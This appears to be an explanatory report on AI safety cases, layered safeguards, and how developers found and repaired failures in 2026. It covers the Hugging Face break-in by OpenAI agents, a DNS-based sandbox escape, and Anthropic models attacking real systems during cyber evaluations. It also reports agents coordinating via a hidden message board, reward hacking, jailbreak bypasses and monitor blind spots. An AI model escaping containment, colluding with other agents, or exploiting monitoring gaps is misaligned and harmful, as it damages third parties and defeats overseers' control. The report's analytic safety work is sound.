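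Safeguards slow attackers down, so fewer of them get as far with the model's help. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could work through them in 20 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the same progress takes 60. If half of all attackers would spend 20 days on the project but only 5% would spend 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far with the model's help by 90%.

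The safety case has three main claims. The first is that the model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. The second is that this help will not exceed the limit if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

The procedures matter because a safeguard that passes its tests may fail later, when many more people attack it. The developer therefore keeps a red team working after release and promises to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still need time to finish their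 projects.

This delay disappears if an attacker can do serious harm with a few requests in a few days, a case that Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their uplift model also assumes that safeguards help only by slowing attackers down. They call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and warn that cautious choices at every step could make it "cry wolf". Still, a critic can change one input, such as the number of attempts, and see how much the result changes.

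### Safety cases for training runs

Clymer and colleagues assume that the model is finished and that outsiders use it through the developer's own systems. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation covering an earlier stage, the training run, when a model can already do harm.

An argument for a training run has to be different because the model itself may be the attacker. The developer has to show that the training environment would contain the model, that monitors would notice an escape attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The model also changes while staff are relying on the argument. If they tested containment against a checkpoint that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, they can't assume it will hold against one that solves 60%. A good argument would therefore include a limit, set in advance, on how much the model can improve before the argument becomes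 invalid, much like an alert threshold that triggers a new assessment.

OpenAI is starting with documentation and working up to full safety cases. This is sensible because writing the argument down exposes gaps even when nobody can yet quantify the risk. But a document wouldn't limit the run if the developer could complete it without ruling anything out.

### When layers fail together

If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and delayed monitoring also misses 10%, multiplying the two suggests that only 1% get past both. But layers with shared blind spots don't fail independently, so the right calculation is:

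share that gets past both = share that gets past the classifier × share of those that monitoring also misses

If monitoring misses half of the attacks that got past the classifier, 5% get past both, five times as many as the simple multiplication gives. If the share of attacks stopped is roughly the share of uplift removed, the two layers would be just good enough for the current model in the example but not for the next one.

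Developers need to test safety measures both individually and together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing each measure alone makes it easier to locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal problems between components that work correctly on their own.

A much simpler fault, such as a misapplied software flag, can also make layers fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that staff needed to review conversations later. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them had weak screening. So access controls, classifiers and delayed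 monitoring all failed on the same traffic.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought that other unknown gaps of the same kind were more likely to exist.

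No amount of red-teaming the public product would have found this failure. The example safety case also handles this kind of failure least well. To argue that safeguards will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to remove them, but at Anthropic an internal setting removed them. A developer should therefore check regularly that its safeguards are running on every route to the model, for instance by sending harmless test messages that they ought to block.

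### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an unusually detailed public attempt to infer an overall level of risk from test results. Its 186 pages cover misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates the risk from each as low.

For misalignment, Anthropic first lists eight pathways to catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help future models, and a model copying its own weights out of the company. It then breaks the risk into three factors:

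risk = chance that misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left after mitigation

The chance that misalignment occurs depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The expected harm depends largely on its capabilities. The remaining share depends on monitoring, containment and the speed of the company's response. Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment, which thezvi sets out claim by claim:

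| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Would mitigations prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known from behaviour already seen | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

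Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In tests, they did badly at disguising their actions and at working through problems without writing down their reasoning. If they can't hide misbehaviour, the fact that staff have seen nothing catastrophic is evidence about their propensities. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert action were false.

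The evidence on propensity is mixed. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. But the company had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing.

Anthropic argues that a model would need many steps to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one. One of its monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten such actions and the monitor detects half of those it checks. Each action has a 12.5% chance of detection, so the chance of catching at least one is about 74%. But this assumes that each detection is independent of the others, the same assumption made for layers of safeguards. Anthropic admits that a model sufficiently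 aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring.

There is also direct evidence that staff can miss things. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Nobody at the company noticed until a large review after OpenAI's problems.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified a rating of "very low", but it chose "low", one step higher than in February. It attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web, senior people at the company argued on both sides. In a later review, METR tentatively agreed with "low", mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

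Moving up a step was reasonable, but the boundary between "low" and "very low" is undefined. Anthropic said it called an earlier pilot report on sabotage a "risk report" because it was not claiming to have achieved a specific level of risk set beforehand. Using numbers wouldn't solve this by itself. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low.

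In the biological part of the report, Anthropic estimates the risk from new weapons far more destructive than past ones. It gives each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful group's weapon a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these ranges if there are about ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so a safety factor of 2 or 4 would cover little of the uncertainty. But critics can now dispute a particular step, and thezvi calls the estimate for use much too low.

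### Why misalignment is harder to score

A developer can measure how well safeguards prevent misuse by paying red-teamers to attack them. The red-teamers have the same goal as a real attacker, and the developer knows when they succeed. In tests for misalignment, the possible attacker is the model being tested, which may behave well because it recognises the test.

Researchers can try to make a test look more real, but the results are hard to interpret. After Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This counts against the explanation that it had acted that way because it believed everything was an exercise. In the original incidents, however, the models kept to their assigned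 tasks, never tried to conceal what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. The episode therefore suggests poor judgement but not a hidden plan, and there is no agreed way to weigh these two findings together.

The number of attempts, which was 50 in the misuse example, is also much harder to estimate. Suppose a developer checks a million tasks and finds no sabotage. If its monitors catch every case, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million, which could still mean up to 3,000 cases across a billion tasks a year. If the monitors catch only one case in ten, there could be up to 30,000. To tell which figure applies, the developer needs to know how well its monitors catch behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

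Developers test their methods for detecting misbehavior on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. These models may be easier to catch than ones whose faults arose by accident. Monitors also rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and training can teach a model to make that reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic found that errors had exposed the reasoning to the scoring process in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It believes this exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

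Even gathering the evidence takes a lot of work. The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Safety researchers had hoped to base a safety case on one of three arguments: that the model is unable to do harm, that it is aligned, or that controls would stop it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models. Without monitoring, they could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the team could not rely on inability alone and had to work through nine pathways to catastrophe.

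## Finding weaknesses in use and repairing them

A mitigation can prove too weak within days of a release, even after careful testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Developers therefore keep looking for weaknesses after release and add to the planned mitigations when they find one.

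### Why planned mitigations fall short

A model may be more capable than the designers of its mitigations expected. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes that it had tested beforehand. Sandboxes are isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got out in July 2026 by combining several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had anticipated a similar problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in early April its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company then moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

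Developers sometimes face a kind of danger that nobody planned for. OpenAI intended most of the agents in its evaluations to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and shared routes to the internet. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A developer who planned safeguards around what one agent can do alone would underestimate a group like this.

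Lists of dangerous tasks can go out of date for the same reason. When Anthropic published its categories of cyber use for Fable 5, it counted testing cryptographic protocols for research as low-risk. That would be the wrong category for a model that could break widely used encryption.

Attackers also change their methods. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In each case, the company disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but attackers may have chosen models that were easier to get or misuse.

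A mitigation that works in one setting may be missing in another. For eleven months, contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers that protected its public products. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. The company has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

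Some mitigations never worked as well as their tests suggested. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal how recklessly its models would behave in some cybersecurity evaluations. Its testers had never tried an exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### How weaknesses come to light

Bug bounties reveal some weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Its ongoing scheme also tests whether the company's own monitoring can detect weaknesses (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). But a bounty works only while reporting a jailbreak is worth more than selling it, so Anthropic also uses its searches of black markets to judge whether its rewards are high enough, and regularly checks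 how many red-teamers are active.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the previous May. Its threat intelligence work had found none in private forums either. The company conceded that it could not tell whether none existed or it had failed to get into the places where people share them.

Routine checks have a similar limit, because they cover only the routes that staff think to include. Anthropic sends identical test prompts through its own systems and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services to confirm that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. These checks did not include the contractor platforms, so the gap there lasted until April.

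Outsiders exposed several of the most important weaknesses of 2026. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They had used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. In July, OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked another company prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found similar cases.

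### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

While working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The warning signs began two months earlier. These are the main dates, from the blog post and from OpenAI's technical report:

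| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |
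| 7–8 July | Evaluations restarted, and agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | Began stopping the runs, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the break-in. The staff who answered the June alert had worked out that agents were using a message board, but that knowledge did not reach the leaders in charge a week later. So OpenAI treated the July outage as a damaged software service and missed the larger failure of containment. It blocked the routes it knew about, and agents found another one the day after evaluations restarted.

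Developers switch off some safeguards in these tests to measure everything a model can do, so containment and monitoring have to prevent any harm. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

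The test itself also contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means kept looking for other ways.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. A dangerous action automatically alerts researchers and security engineers. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also separating its systems further, so that breaking into one does not give access to the internet or the others. It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

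Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another escape that month, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused the model.

### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open from the start in test environments built by an outside partner. Three models attacked real organisations. One got into a database with several hundred rows of company data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

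Anthropic started its search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

In August, while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other incident as serious.

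Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

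The correction affects which repair is needed. If the only fault was an open connection, closing it would be enough. If the models also tend to ignore signs that they are doing real harm, they could do harm wherever they have internet access. A case at UK AISI supports the second possibility. Testers there deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

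Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and paused some training environments.

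It asked outside testers to follow new rules when they use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model. Before starting, testers should confirm that the exercise has a solution and have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

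Anthropic then checked its monitors against the incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers that supervise its coding agent would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious software incident, which worried Anthropic most, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

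In a reconstruction of one scenario, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

### A repair, step by step

The Fable 5 case shows how a developer repairs a safeguard for a released model. The first step is to judge how serious the reported bypass is. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguard and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It therefore considered the bypass minor.

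Next comes a severity rating. The industry had no agreed scale, which made it hard for Anthropic and the government to discuss how serious the bypass was. After the case, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
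- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find out about it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

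Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before any other tool could find it would have rated highly. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The capability score measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak may score close to zero if several companies' models can help with the same dangerous attack.

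A developer may need a temporary block while its staff work on a proper fix. For Fable 5, the block was drastic because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. For the most severe jailbreaks in future, Anthropic promises to start applying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

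Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It did not say how often the technique had worked before, or how well the classifier stops variations on it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This finding is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but gives little indication of how much the repair improved them.

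Anthropic published its account on 30 June and restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it. As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Strict cyber safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face used a commercial model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, the model's guardrails hampered the work. Hugging Face switched to an open-source model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

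#### How quickly repairs have to happen

Before 2026, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Whether it can keep to that depends on how often new ones appear as well as on how quickly it fixes them. If they do not overlap:

share of days exposed = average days to repair ÷ average days between new jailbreaks

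Suppose a new jailbreak becomes public every 70 days. If each repair takes a week, users can exploit a public jailbreak on 10% of days. This rises to 20% if repairs take two weeks and to 30% if they take three, well above what Anthropic expected.

By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all except the latest jailbreaks that its bounty program and outside testers had found, though it said the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. The delay would have mattered more if one of those jailbreaks had become public.

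A weakness does damage from the day it appears, and finding it often takes longer than repairing it. Anthropic contained the contractors' use of the stolen API key within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Finding the problem a week earlier would have shortened the exposure far more than halving the repair time, which would have saved only 45 minutes. Anthropic's January incident and the gap on its contractor platforms both went undiscovered for months.

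### When a patch is enough

A patch is probably enough if the weakness is narrow, the fix also stops close variations, and another safeguard would limit the harm if someone found a new way through. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 bypass was narrow, and the company had other safeguards behind the classifier. Retraining the classifier was a reasonable response.

When the same kind of failure returns after a repair, the design is more likely to be at fault. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet through the same software service three days after staff had taken it offline for repairs. If OpenAI had only blocked one more route, it would still have had to find every flaw before its models did. It needed a safeguard that would still work after an escape, so the new monitoring and the separation between systems matter more than any single patch.

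A developer can use its jailbreak reports to check whether repairs are strengthening its classifier. Anthropic has found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also fix others that nobody has discovered. If so, red-teamers should need longer to find each new jailbreak. If they took 300 hours to find the first and still take 300 hours to find another after ten repairs, the repairs are blocking individual attacks without making the classifier much stronger.

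Anthropic first patched its training process, then redesigned it. In February 2026 it noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. By spring, its staff were producing new training environments faster than they could check them. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating or broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

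Some evidence suggests that this work addresses a cause of the agent incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment does not prove that flawed environments caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says they are unlikely to be the only cause. Some flawed environments remained in training because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

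The errors that exposed models' written reasoning to the scoring process have been harder to remove. More than once, Anthropic has believed it had fixed almost all of them and then found more. thezvi argues that outsiders should therefore doubt the latest fix, and the record supports that.

An extra layer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing layers do. Mythos 5's reasoning misled both the model and the monitor that read it, so a second monitor of the same kind might have made the same mistake. A block on outgoing connections does not depend on how the model explains its actions.

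## Restricting, delaying or withdrawing a model

If a repair would take too long or leave too much risk, a developer can let fewer people use the model, reduce its own use of it, or put off building it. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Option | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by approved users or through their accounts; theft of the weights |
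| Delayed release | Misuse by outside customers, until the release | Theft of the weights; misuse by employees; harmful actions by the model during testing |
| Limits on internal use | Harmful actions by the model inside the company; its use in building stronger models | Theft of the weights; harm from the uses that continue |
| Delayed training | Every risk from the new model, which doesn't exist yet | Every risk from the models the company already has |
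| Withdrawal | Further misuse through the developer's own service | Harm from what users have already obtained; theft of the weights; copies that other people hold |

Only delayed training deals with theft of the new model's weights, because there is nothing yet to steal.

### Vetted access and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and the restriction gave defenders time to fix some of them before attackers had a similar tool. Such a head start lasts only until another developer releases a similarly capable model, so it helps most with flaws that defenders can fix quickly.

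By November, Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, so Fable's stricter blocks needn't stop their work.

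But the two versions share a model, so a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards on Fable, the public version, could expose abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved organisations.

Approved users are blocked less often, so the vetting has to be very good. In the earlier misuse example, 50 groups a year attempt an attack. If all 50 use a public version whose safeguards remove 97.5% of the uplift, the remaining uplift is the same as if 1.25 groups had an unprotected model. Mistakenly approving two of the 50 for an unprotected version would therefore do more harm than the public release. The danger is smaller when approved users keep some safeguards, as they normally did with Mythos Preview, which had classifiers for biology.

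An attacker may not need to pass the vetting. The contractors who obtained an API key in early 2026 used it to run Mythos Preview without those classifiers. A developer can make leaked keys less useful by tying each key to one organisation's computers and monitoring approved accounts at least as closely as public ones.

### Delaying a release

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause lasts until the company's misuse classifiers improve. It has delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A pause on general release still allows a limited release to vetted users.

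This is a sensible reason to wait, since classifiers are the main protection for a public version. But outsiders can't easily check a condition such as "until the classifiers improve". A firmer condition would specify a test and a score. For the next model in the earlier example, the developer could promise to wait until its safeguards removed at least 97.5% of the uplift and blocked no more than a stated share of harmless requests.

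Holding back a finished model does not reduce the dangers it poses inside the company. Most of the activity in the break-in at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a later release date would not have prevented the break-in. Employees can also misuse an unreleased model.

Delaying a model's release does not protect its weights from theft. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing them each month, the chance over a six-month delay is about 6%. A long delay can also leave outsiders unaware of what the newest models can do, because independent researchers mostly test models they can access.

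### Limits on internal use

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. It gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

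OpenAI said in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products. Unlike a full stop, a selective pause lets harmless work continue, but staff have to know what each job can access. OpenAI misjudged this in July, when it restarted evaluations and its agents got back onto the internet the next day.

Internal limits can also slow the use of AI to build better AI. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that is more capable than any before it, the company now waits 14 days before letting that model help with research on building stronger ones. Constantin notes that this limit came weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays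 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The wait gives staff a chance to find faults in a model before it helps create its successor. Without the wait, a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage safety work, for example, could affect the next model before anyone had finished testing the first.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei has proposed a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Suppose a company trains a frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

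Two weeks is also a short time to find a subtle fault. Anthropic took six months to produce its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and one of the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations went unnoticed for about seven months. The company calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may become longer.

### Delaying training

#### OpenAI in September 2026

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when OpenAI was testing an agent on a task that involved searching for information. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that converts website names into numerical addresses, and it used this to send questions to a public chatbot. Blocking ordinary web traffic doesn't close this route, because a resolver may have to send a request outside the isolated system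 to get an answer, and that request can carry a message.

The access was limited, but OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and monitoring only a month earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. Micah Carroll, who works there, said all inference for those models had stopped too, meaning nobody was running them. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming of the system. It told the Associated Press it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

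For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) recounts. The same exercise revealed a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI also resumed internal use of the models and barred internet access for frontier training.

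The second condition was clearly worth having. If OpenAI had closed only the DNS gap, it would have restarted training in environments with other flaws that its own agents could find.

The evidence that the new protections were sufficient is weaker, because OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. It gave this account on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had described vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

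#### Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models so that it could improve their alignment and the security of their weights. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It had no duty to delay, because in February it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

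Amodei wrote that the company had decided its next models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated.

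A delay makes a model safer only if the developer uses the time well. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are signs of real effort, but the number of fixes is a poor measure of how hard the weights now are to steal, because a thief may need only one remaining flaw.

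Anthropic's delay has an advantage over OpenAI's because it began before there was a new model that could escape or be stolen. OpenAI was already training and testing its most capable models when it found the gap in September. But OpenAI knew of a specific fault and could test whether it had fixed it, while Anthropic has to judge whether its alignment and security have improved enough overall. The pressure on Anthropic to start will also grow as January approaches.

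### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, only three days earlier. The stated concern was that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

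Export controls restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It presumably had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones.

Both models returned on 1 July. The main change for Fable 5 was the new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

People still disagree about whether the bypass justified a withdrawal. Anthropic considered it minor because weaker models could do the same things. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged even the old safeguards extremely strong, which supports Anthropic's view. But Amazon's researchers tested only some cases, and the bypass might have worked on more dangerous ones.

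The government's authority over releases is also unclear. Only days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order allowing developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) reports that advocates of market-led development were pleased that the programme was voluntary. Lawfare argues that the government has nonetheless created a licensing system in practice.

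Anthropic did not oppose such government powers in principle. Two days before the withdrawal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A required test would at least have given the company and the government a shared result to debate.

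A less drastic option might have been to send cybersecurity questions to a weaker model while Anthropic trained the new classifier, as it was already doing with biology questions. This would have kept Fable 5 available for most other work, but it would have relied on a classifier to recognise the dangerous questions just after researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. A very broad classifier would be harder to fool but would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

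When a developer withdraws a model, users keep the answers and code they got from it, and attackers can switch to a competitor's model. Defenders also lose access, which matters if they were using the model to fix flaws that attackers already know about.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 simply by no longer answering requests, because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them has a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Removing the original download page doesn't affect those copies, and their owners can share them.

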